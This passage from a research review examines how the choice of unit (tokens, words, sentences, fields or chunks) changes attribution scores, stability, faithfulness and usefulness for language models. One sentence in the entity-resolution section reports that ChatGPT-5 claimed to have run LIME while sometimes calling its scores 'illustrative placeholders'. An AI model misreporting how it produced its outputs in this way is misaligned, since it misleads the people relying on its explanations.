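"Palm", "Coast" and "FL" score 0.3 each, so the indirect score of "Palm Coast" is 0.6. If the analyst merges "Palm" and "Coast", the model needs only two units, and "Palm Coast" and "FL" score 0.5 each. Merging all three words gives a score of 1.0, while their separate scores add up to 0.9. With Shapley values, the sum would equal the merged score in this last case, because no unit outside the group is involved.

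Kernel SHAP also fits a linear surrogate, but it requires the scores to add up to the right total. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, show that direct group scores solve the same kind of regression, with groups as the units. In the three-word model, the output is 0 for all six combinations of words other than the full prompt and the empty one, so a regression on these six alone would give every word a score of zero. Requiring the scores to add up to 1 changes each of them to 1/3. Direct and indirect scores still disagree, since merging "Palm" and "Coast" gives the pair a score of 1/2, while their separate scores add up to 2/3.

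### Reading and reporting scores

Shapley and surrogate scores are comparable only within one segmentation. This matters most for tools that refine their units as they go, such as MExGen and CafGa. If a sentence stays whole but its score drops from 0.4 in the first round to 0.3 in the second, splitting its neighbours may have caused the drop, so the model does not necessarily rely on the sentence less. The sentence's leave-one-out score would be the same in both rounds, so it can serve as a check.

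Researchers should publish the segmentation with the scores and state whether a phrase's score is direct or indirect. Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices, including the reference input and how the method perturbs the input, but segmentation is not one of them.

Longer units tend to score higher, so scores in a list that mixes words with sentences are hard to compare. Dividing each score by the number of words makes them comparable only if each word contributes independently. Suppose the model gives its output only when ten particular words are all present, and the analyst has merged five of them into a sentence and left the other five separate. The sentence and each of the five words then get a direct Shapley score of 1/6. Dividing the sentence's score by its length gives 1/30 per word, a fifth of each separate word's score, although all ten words are equally necessary.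 To compare two stretches of text fairly, the analyst should treat both as whole units or split both into words.

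## Do larger units give more stable, faithful and useful explanations?

Grouping words changes what a score measures. It may also make the score more dependable or easier to use, and Zafar and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2021. Their experiment is the main direct comparison of tokens with sentences, but the classifiers it used (BERT, RoBERTa and a compressed version of each) are much smaller than today's language models.

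They trained these four models on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, sorting medical abstracts by the patient's condition, and telling promotional Wikipedia articles from neutral ones. They then scored tokens and sentences with SHAP. In their main results, they computed sentence scores directly rather than by summing token scores.

### Stability between models and between runs

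An explanation should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and it should change when the model does. Zafar and colleagues checked this with three comparisons, each on 12 combinations of model and task:

| Comparison | Desired result | Cases in which sentences did better |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model, trained from different random starting weights | The same units score highest | 8 of 12 |
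| A trained model and a copy with its final layers randomised | Different units score highest | 10 of 12 |
| Ten runs of SHAP on the same model and text | The same units score highest | 12 of 12 |

The comparison between two explanations used a list of the highest-scoring quarter of the units in each. The score was the number of units in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no units in common.

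For BERT on film reviews, the two trained copies had exactly the same top sentences in 53 per cent of reviews, but never exactly the same top tokens. The trained and randomised models shared no top sentences in 49 per cent of reviews, and shared no top tokens in only 8 per cent.

On the Wikipedia articles, by contrast, the two trained copies of each of the four models agreed less on sentences than on tokens. The trained and randomised models also agreed less on sentences, which counts as a better result in the table. But noisy sentence rankings would produce both results, because they would agree poorly with any other ranking. Sentences did better than tokens in both comparisons in only 6 of the 12 cases, all on film reviews or medical abstracts.

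### The effect of having fewer units

The average film review had 232 words and 10 sentences, and the average medical abstract had 184 words and 8 sentences. The Wikipedia articles averaged 2,603 words and 117 sentences. Sentences therefore had the clearest advantage in the texts with the fewest sentences, so the advantage may have had nothing to do with their meaning.

Chance gives a useful comparison. The table shows how two completely random rankings would overlap, treating each word as one token:

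| Units | Size of the top quarter | Identical lists | Nothing in common | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sentences | 2 | 4% | 54% | 0 |
| 10 sentences | 2 | 2% | 62% | 0 |
| 10 sentences | 3 | 1% | 29% | 0.20 |
| 232 tokens | 58 | Almost never | Almost never | 0.14 |

Random rankings of ten sentences would have nothing in common between 29 and 62 per cent of the time, so chance could explain the 49 per cent for the trained and randomised models. With eight sentences, random rankings would typically overlap 14 points less than random rankings of tokens. Zafar and colleagues found differences on the medical abstracts of between 17 points less and 2 points more, so this comparison provides little evidence that sentences are better than tokens.

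The agreement between trained copies is more convincing, because chance would produce identical lists of sentences in at most a few per cent of reviews, far below 53 per cent. But comparing that figure with zero for tokens exaggerates the advantage of sentences. Two lists of 58 tokens that share 55 are nearly the same but don't count as identical. The smallest possible difference between two lists of two sentences is one sentence, which reduces their overlap from 1 to a third.

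The number of units matters even more for agreement between repeated runs. SHAP drew 2,048 samples plus two for each unit. That was enough to try nearly all 1,024 possible combinations in a review with ten sentences, but only a tiny fraction of the about 10<sup>70</sup> combinations in a review with 232 tokens. On film reviews, the top sentences overlapped 62 to 67 points more between runs than the top tokens did. On the Wikipedia articles, where sentences also had far too many combinations to try, the advantage was 12 to 36 points.

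The added stability of larger units helps anyone with a limited number of model runs, but it comes from having fewer scores to estimate. An analyst could also make token scores more stable by drawing more samples.

When Zafar and colleagues summed the token scores in each sentence, repeated runs agreed less on the top sentences than on the top tokens in 8 of 12 cases. There were as many sentences to rank as when SHAP perturbed whole sentences, so a shorter list alone does not make repeated runs agree. For the runs to agree more, SHAP has to perturb whole sentences, which leaves it fewer scores to estimate.

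Summing integrated gradients scores by sentence usually increased the agreement between trained copies on film reviews and medical abstracts, but in 10 of 12 cases it also increased the agreement between the trained and randomised models. This may be because long sentences get large sums under both models, whatever the models have learned.

### Faithfulness and the length of a unit

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so Zafar and colleagues also tested fidelity, or faithfulness. They removed units in order of score until the prediction changed, and recorded how much of the text was gone. A smaller share is better. These are the averages for BERT with SHAP:

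| Task | Tokens | Sentences, direct scores | Sentences, summed token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15% | 61% | 68% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% | 62% |
| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% | 69% |

Tokens did much better on all three tasks. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the important words are spread over the whole text, so nearly every sentence has to be removed before the prediction changes.

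Suppose a review has ten sentences of 23 words, each with two words of praise, and the prediction changes once 12 of these 20 words are removed. With an explanation that scores words, it is enough to remove those 12, or about 5 per cent of the text. With one that scores sentences, six whole sentences have to be removed, or 60 per cent. The sentence-based explanation requires removing more text even if every score is correct, because the praise can't be removed without the words around it.

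Removing scattered words also leaves stranger text than removing whole sentences, which may change some predictions early. The test shows that token scores locate the decisive words more precisely, but it may exaggerate the difference. The advantage of direct over summed scores is also uncertain, because the test removes whole sentences, just as the direct method does when it computes its scores.

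### Drawing a fidelity curve

Stopping when the prediction changes discards information about how the output changed before that point. A fidelity curve, such as CafGa's deletion curve, keeps this information by plotting the change in the output against the amount of text removed. A large area under the curve means the output changed early, so the explanation ranked the important parts first.

As in CafGa, the horizontal axis should count words or tokens, not units. Otherwise an explanation that treated the whole prompt as one unit would look perfect, because removing that unit would remove the whole prompt.

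When the amount of text removed is measured in words, though, a long sentence can have the highest score and still be a poor first choice to remove, because it contains so many words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rank units by score divided by number of tokens when they draw curves for MExGen, which scores some sentences whole and splits others into phrases or words.

Take an invented 100-word prompt in which a 30-word sentence scores 3 and two five-word phrases score 2 and 1. Assume that the effects simply add up, and draw straight lines between the points, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do:

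| Words removed | Change when ranked by score | Change when ranked by score per word |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 |

Over the first 20 words, the average change is 1.0 with one ranking and about 2.6 with the other, although the scores are identical. A comparison of two segmentations can therefore depend on how the researchers ranked the units.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the comparison fair in another way, by perturbing equal amounts of text for spans and single tokens. For each text, it counts the distinct tokens in the top-ranked spans and takes the same number of top-ranked single tokens. It also removes a matching number of random tokens, which shows how much of the change would occur whichever tokens were removed.

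Even when the amount of text perturbed is the same, the result still depends on the replacement rule. *ICE* (2026) tested attribution scores in several languages, once by deleting tokens and once by replacing them with other text. Its faithfulness scores ranged from 12.0 to 82.7 per cent. For Llama 3.1, switching from deletion to replacement lowered the scores for Hindi and Chinese to levels that the paper calls "anti-faithful".

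The same experiments do not fully support the argument that split words make token scores unreliable. *ICE* describes how splitting a word dilutes the score of each piece, but the number of pieces did not predict the results. GPT-2's tokenizer expands Hindi text about 8.1 times and French text 1.8 times, yet its gradient scores reached 66 per cent for Hindi and 15.8 per cent for French. The results depended on the model, the language and the replacement rule as well as the unit.

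### MExGen and PartitionSHAP

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used fidelity curves to compare MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which groups tokens with a fixed tree. They tested three models from before 2025 on news summaries and questions about a passage. The table gives the area under each curve up to the point where 20 per cent of the tokens are gone, so higher is better. C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out are three ways for MExGen to compute its scores:

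| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP in every row. The advantage was large for DistilBart, a summarising model with 306 million parameters, and small for the other two models.

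The comparison changes the scoring method along with the units, so the areas alone can't show that sentences and phrases are better than PartitionSHAP's groups. For Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, PartitionSHAP did better than MExGen with leave-one-out. The gap between C-LIME and leave-one-out, which both use MExGen's approach to choosing units, was also larger than the gap between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP. For this model, the scoring method apparently mattered more than the segmentation.

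The cut-off at 20 per cent may also affect the result. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' curves, C-LIME led for at least the first 10 per cent of tokens before PartitionSHAP overtook it. This may be because MExGen splits only the most important sentences, so once their decisive phrases are gone, the other sentences can only be removed whole. This matters little to a reader who wants the few most important passages, but someone who needs a complete account of the prompt might prefer finer units throughout.

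### Do highlights help people label texts?

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. They recruited participants through Toloka, a website for paid online tasks, and asked each to label 50 film reviews or Wikipedia extracts. One group saw plain text. The others saw text with highlights on the parts that mattered most to BERT, either scattered words or sentences.

Both kinds of highlight covered about 10 per cent of the text. In an average film review, that is 23 words, or roughly one sentence. The researchers cut short any sentence that would have exceeded the limit. They also averaged the token scores within each split word, so the people in the "token" group saw whole words.

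| Highlights | Accuracy, reviews | Minutes, reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Minutes, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 35 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 35 | 0.61 | 52 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 | 0.65 | 34 |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted tokens on both tasks, but on film reviews they did best without any highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights are more useful when the task is hard. The Wikipedia results fit this explanation, though two tasks are too few to establish it.

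The difference between tokens and sentences could also be due to chance. Zafar and colleagues required a *p*-value below 0.017 because they made several comparisons. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of highlight had no effect. It was 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, so neither result met this threshold. The researchers nevertheless describe sentence explanations as "significantly more effective" in their summary of findings.

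Even these *p*-values are probably too low, because the statistical test treats every answer as independent. The 2,150 answers about reviews and 1,950 about Wikipedia came from only about 43 and 39 completed surveys, at 50 answers per survey. If one group happened to include a few careless people, all of their answers would lower its accuracy together.

The time saved on Wikipedia is uncertain for the same reason. People with token highlights took 18 minutes longer on average than people with sentence highlights, but the standard deviation within each group was at least 19 minutes.

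The task also limits what the study can show about explanations. Participants tried to give the correct label, not to predict what BERT would do or why. BERT's label was correct more than 90 per cent of the time on both datasets, but a highlight can help someone find the right answer without helping them notice when the model relies on the wrong evidence.

### What practitioners prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations of DistilBart's summaries, and analysed answers from 88 people. In one comparison, one display scored only sentences, while the other split the important sentences into phrases. Participants chose the more detailed display 56.2 per cent of the time and the sentence display 43.8 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

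Practitioners may still have a preference despite this result. If 56 per cent of them preferred the detailed display, a study would need about 500 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference. They may also want different units for different tasks, which an average would hide.

The survey also shows that the explanations practitioners find convincing are not necessarily those that best predict the effect of removing text. On short summaries by DistilBart, C-LIME and L-SHAP had equal areas under their fidelity curves, well above PartitionSHAP's. But participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP for explaining how the model wrote the summary. They also tended to rate PartitionSHAP above L-SHAP, although this difference was not significant at the corrected threshold.

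Boyle and colleagues found a clearer preference in their study of CafGa, which lets people choose the units. Ten people, four of them new to machine learning, used it to make explanations for five kinds of task. Four experts then looked at ten sets of three explanations, one made by a person, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful in each set:

| Task | Made by a person | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
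|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in a prompt | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Questions about a long article | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Overall | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The hand-made groups did best on questions that combine several facts. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people can isolate the clause containing each fact, while automatic methods sometimes produce groups that make little sense to a reader.

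Four people made ten choices each, giving only about 40 judgements, and some rows of the table are based on just a few. The judgements are not independent, because each person made several and all four worked with explanations from the same small group of makers. Boyle and colleagues name the small sample as a limitation.

A preference for hand-made groups may also reflect how people would solve the task themselves. If the person who made the groups and the judge both think the answer should depend on a certain clause, a display that isolates that clause will look sensible to both, whether or not the model used it. The experts judged helpfulness rather than fidelity, so their choices can't rule this out.

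Making explanations by hand also takes skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices gave CafGa 3.0 for ease of use and the experienced users gave it 5.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with average ratings of 6.3 and 5.8.

### The best unit can depend on the method

Work from 2026 uses newer models and more complicated tasks. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim in a conversation back to its origin. Suppose an airline's AI agent tells a customer that their insurance will pay a full refund. The agent may have based this claim on its own earlier message, which combined the customer's reason for cancelling with a database search result. The method scores the earlier text, selects the most relevant turns of the conversation and repeats the process for each one.

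In a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, they compared words with sentences as the units for scoring. They used 122 claims from two sets of conversations, and measured how well the links between turns matched a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scoring method | First set of conversations | Second set of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Sentences better by 0.16 | Sentences better by 0.13 |
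| AT2, a learned weighting of attention | Sentences better by 0.11 | Mixed results |
| AttnTrace, attention over random samples of the context | Words better | Words better by 0.07 |

These methods read the model's attention weights, which often concentrate on punctuation and other uninformative tokens. A turn gets the score of its highest-scoring unit, so when the units are words, one comma with a high weight can make the whole turn look important. When the units are sentences, the other tokens in the sentence dilute the comma's effect.

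AttnTrace already reduces such noise by repeatedly sampling parts of the context. Tang and colleagues suggest that smaller units help by giving it finer control over what each sample includes. Using words also raised the share of original sources it found in the second set of conversations by 28 percentage points. But AttnTrace ran so much more slowly with words that the team used sentences for its main experiments.

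The experiment covers only one model. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked some of them. The experiment measures whether a method finds the turns that appear to contain the source of a claim, not whether removing those turns would change the claim. It still shows that the same change of unit can help one attribution method and harm another, so a result for SHAP or LIME may not carry over to other methods.

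### Whether scores at two levels agree

If token scores and scores for larger units describe the same behaviour, they should roughly agree. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this for models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They compared scores for whole fields, such as "Sensor: Full-frame CMOS" in a camera's record, with scores for the words inside them. The tests covered ten datasets and used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

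They first asked the models to explain themselves by scoring each field or word. They averaged the word scores within each field, ranked the fields by these averages and compared this ranking with the one from the field scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Tau was often close to 0.

This disagreement across levels is less surprising given that the models had no fixed way of calculating the scores. When the researchers asked how they had calculated them, Llama described different procedures for different records. ChatGPT-5 often claimed to have run LIME, but sometimes described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

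Perturbation improved the agreement only slightly. CERTA, a method designed for this task, copies values from another record until the model changes its decision, and scores a field by how often changing it was necessary. Its average tau was 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.15 means the two rankings put about 58 per cent of pairs of fields in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

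Averaging the word scores may cause some of the disagreement. In "Nikon D850", the word "D850" may determine the decision while "Nikon" has no effect, because both records name the same maker. The average then gives the field only half the score of "D850". Teofili and colleagues did not report the same comparison with sums or maximums, so their result shows only that averaged word scores are a poor substitute for field scores. Other ways of combining word scores may work better.

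They also removed the highest-scoring fields or words and measured how quickly the models' accuracy fell. On their scale, where lower is better, CERTA and another perturbation method generally scored below 0.1 with either unit. The models' own explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 for fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words. In this test, the method mattered much more than the unit. But the test removes a share of the features rather than of the text, so it can't precisely compare fields with words.

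### How much text a model should cite

Citations raise a similar question about units. Many systems ask a model to cite one or more sentences for each statement, so that a reader can check it quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested whether models cite better when the units are larger. Citation differs from attribution because the model names the passages that support its answer, and nobody removes them to test whether they affected it.

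The study divided long documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and gave four models the whole document each time. A separate model judged whether each cited chunk was relevant and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement. The study combined these judgments into a score between 0 and 1.

Larger chunks contain more text, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount constant. Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar numbers of cited sentences. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

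| Sentences cited per statement | Score with the finest usable chunks | Best score | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 | 0.588 | 2 sentences |
| 4–7 | 0.507 | 0.687 | 4 sentences |
| 8–15 | 0.372 | 0.667 | 8 sentences |
| 16–31 | 0.398 | 0.677 | 4 sentences |

The best unit size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of four models and four ranges of cited text, and it was four or eight sentences in 12 of them. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III and a later sentence gives the family relationship that the answer needs. With single sentences as units, the model cited the sentence with the name and left out the rest of the evidence. A larger chunk kept the evidence together.

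The benefit varied greatly between models. For statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, choosing the best chunk size improved the score by 2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 34 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, 70 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 97 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. The smallest model scored higher than the two largest with two-sentence chunks, but lower than both with four-sentence chunks. If a benchmark uses one fixed chunk size, that choice can therefore affect which model looks best.

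Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule, which counts a chunk as relevant if it contains any relevant information. If one sentence in eight is relevant, citing all eight as a single chunk gets full marks for relevance, while citing them separately gets one eighth. The rule for support does not have this bias, because it is applied to all the cited text together.

Models that cite the same amount of text may also be supporting different kinds of statements. A model that cites eight separate sentences may be writing a broad summary, whereas a model with eight-sentence chunks cites eight sentences even for a simple fact. The comparison would be cleaner if every model had to support the same list of statements with each chunk size.

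### A study that could settle the question

A larger study would need to separate the effect of a unit's meaning from the effect of its length. Researchers could score the same prompts using tokens, words, phrases and sentences, and also using control chunks that match the sentences in number and length but have boundaries mid-sentence. If the control chunks gave equally stable scores, the advantage of sentences would come from having fewer units. If sentences gave more stable scores than the chunks, their advantage would come at least partly from expressing complete thoughts.

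The study should use several current language models and both short and long prompts, since sentences lost their advantage on the long Wikipedia articles in the comparison between trained copies. It should also use more than one attribution method, because the best unit in *Tokengeist* depended on the method. Each method would need enough model runs to produce stable scores, so that tokens don't do worse merely because their scores are harder to estimate. The researchers would then subtract the overlap expected from random rankings of the same number of units.

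To test faithfulness, researchers would remove the same number of words for every segmentation and repeat the test with several replacement rules. They would also need some changes that don't follow any of the units, such as rewriting a passage to leave out one fact. Otherwise, each unit would have an advantage on tests that remove text by that unit.

A study of usefulness would have to ask people to predict how the model's answer changes after a specific edit, such as replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". This would test whether they understand the model, unlike asking them to label a review or choose a favourite display. Some questions should concern a single phrase and others a whole passage, because the most useful unit may depend on the question. A control group should see no attribution scores.

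Detecting a difference between tokens and sentences would require much larger groups than those in the 2021 study, which had about 12 to 15 people each. Suppose the true difference is four percentage points, about what Zafar and colleagues observed, and each person answers 50 questions. If each person's answers are even slightly correlated with one another (0.05), an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the same corrected threshold would require roughly 130 to 210 people per group, depending on how hard the questions are.
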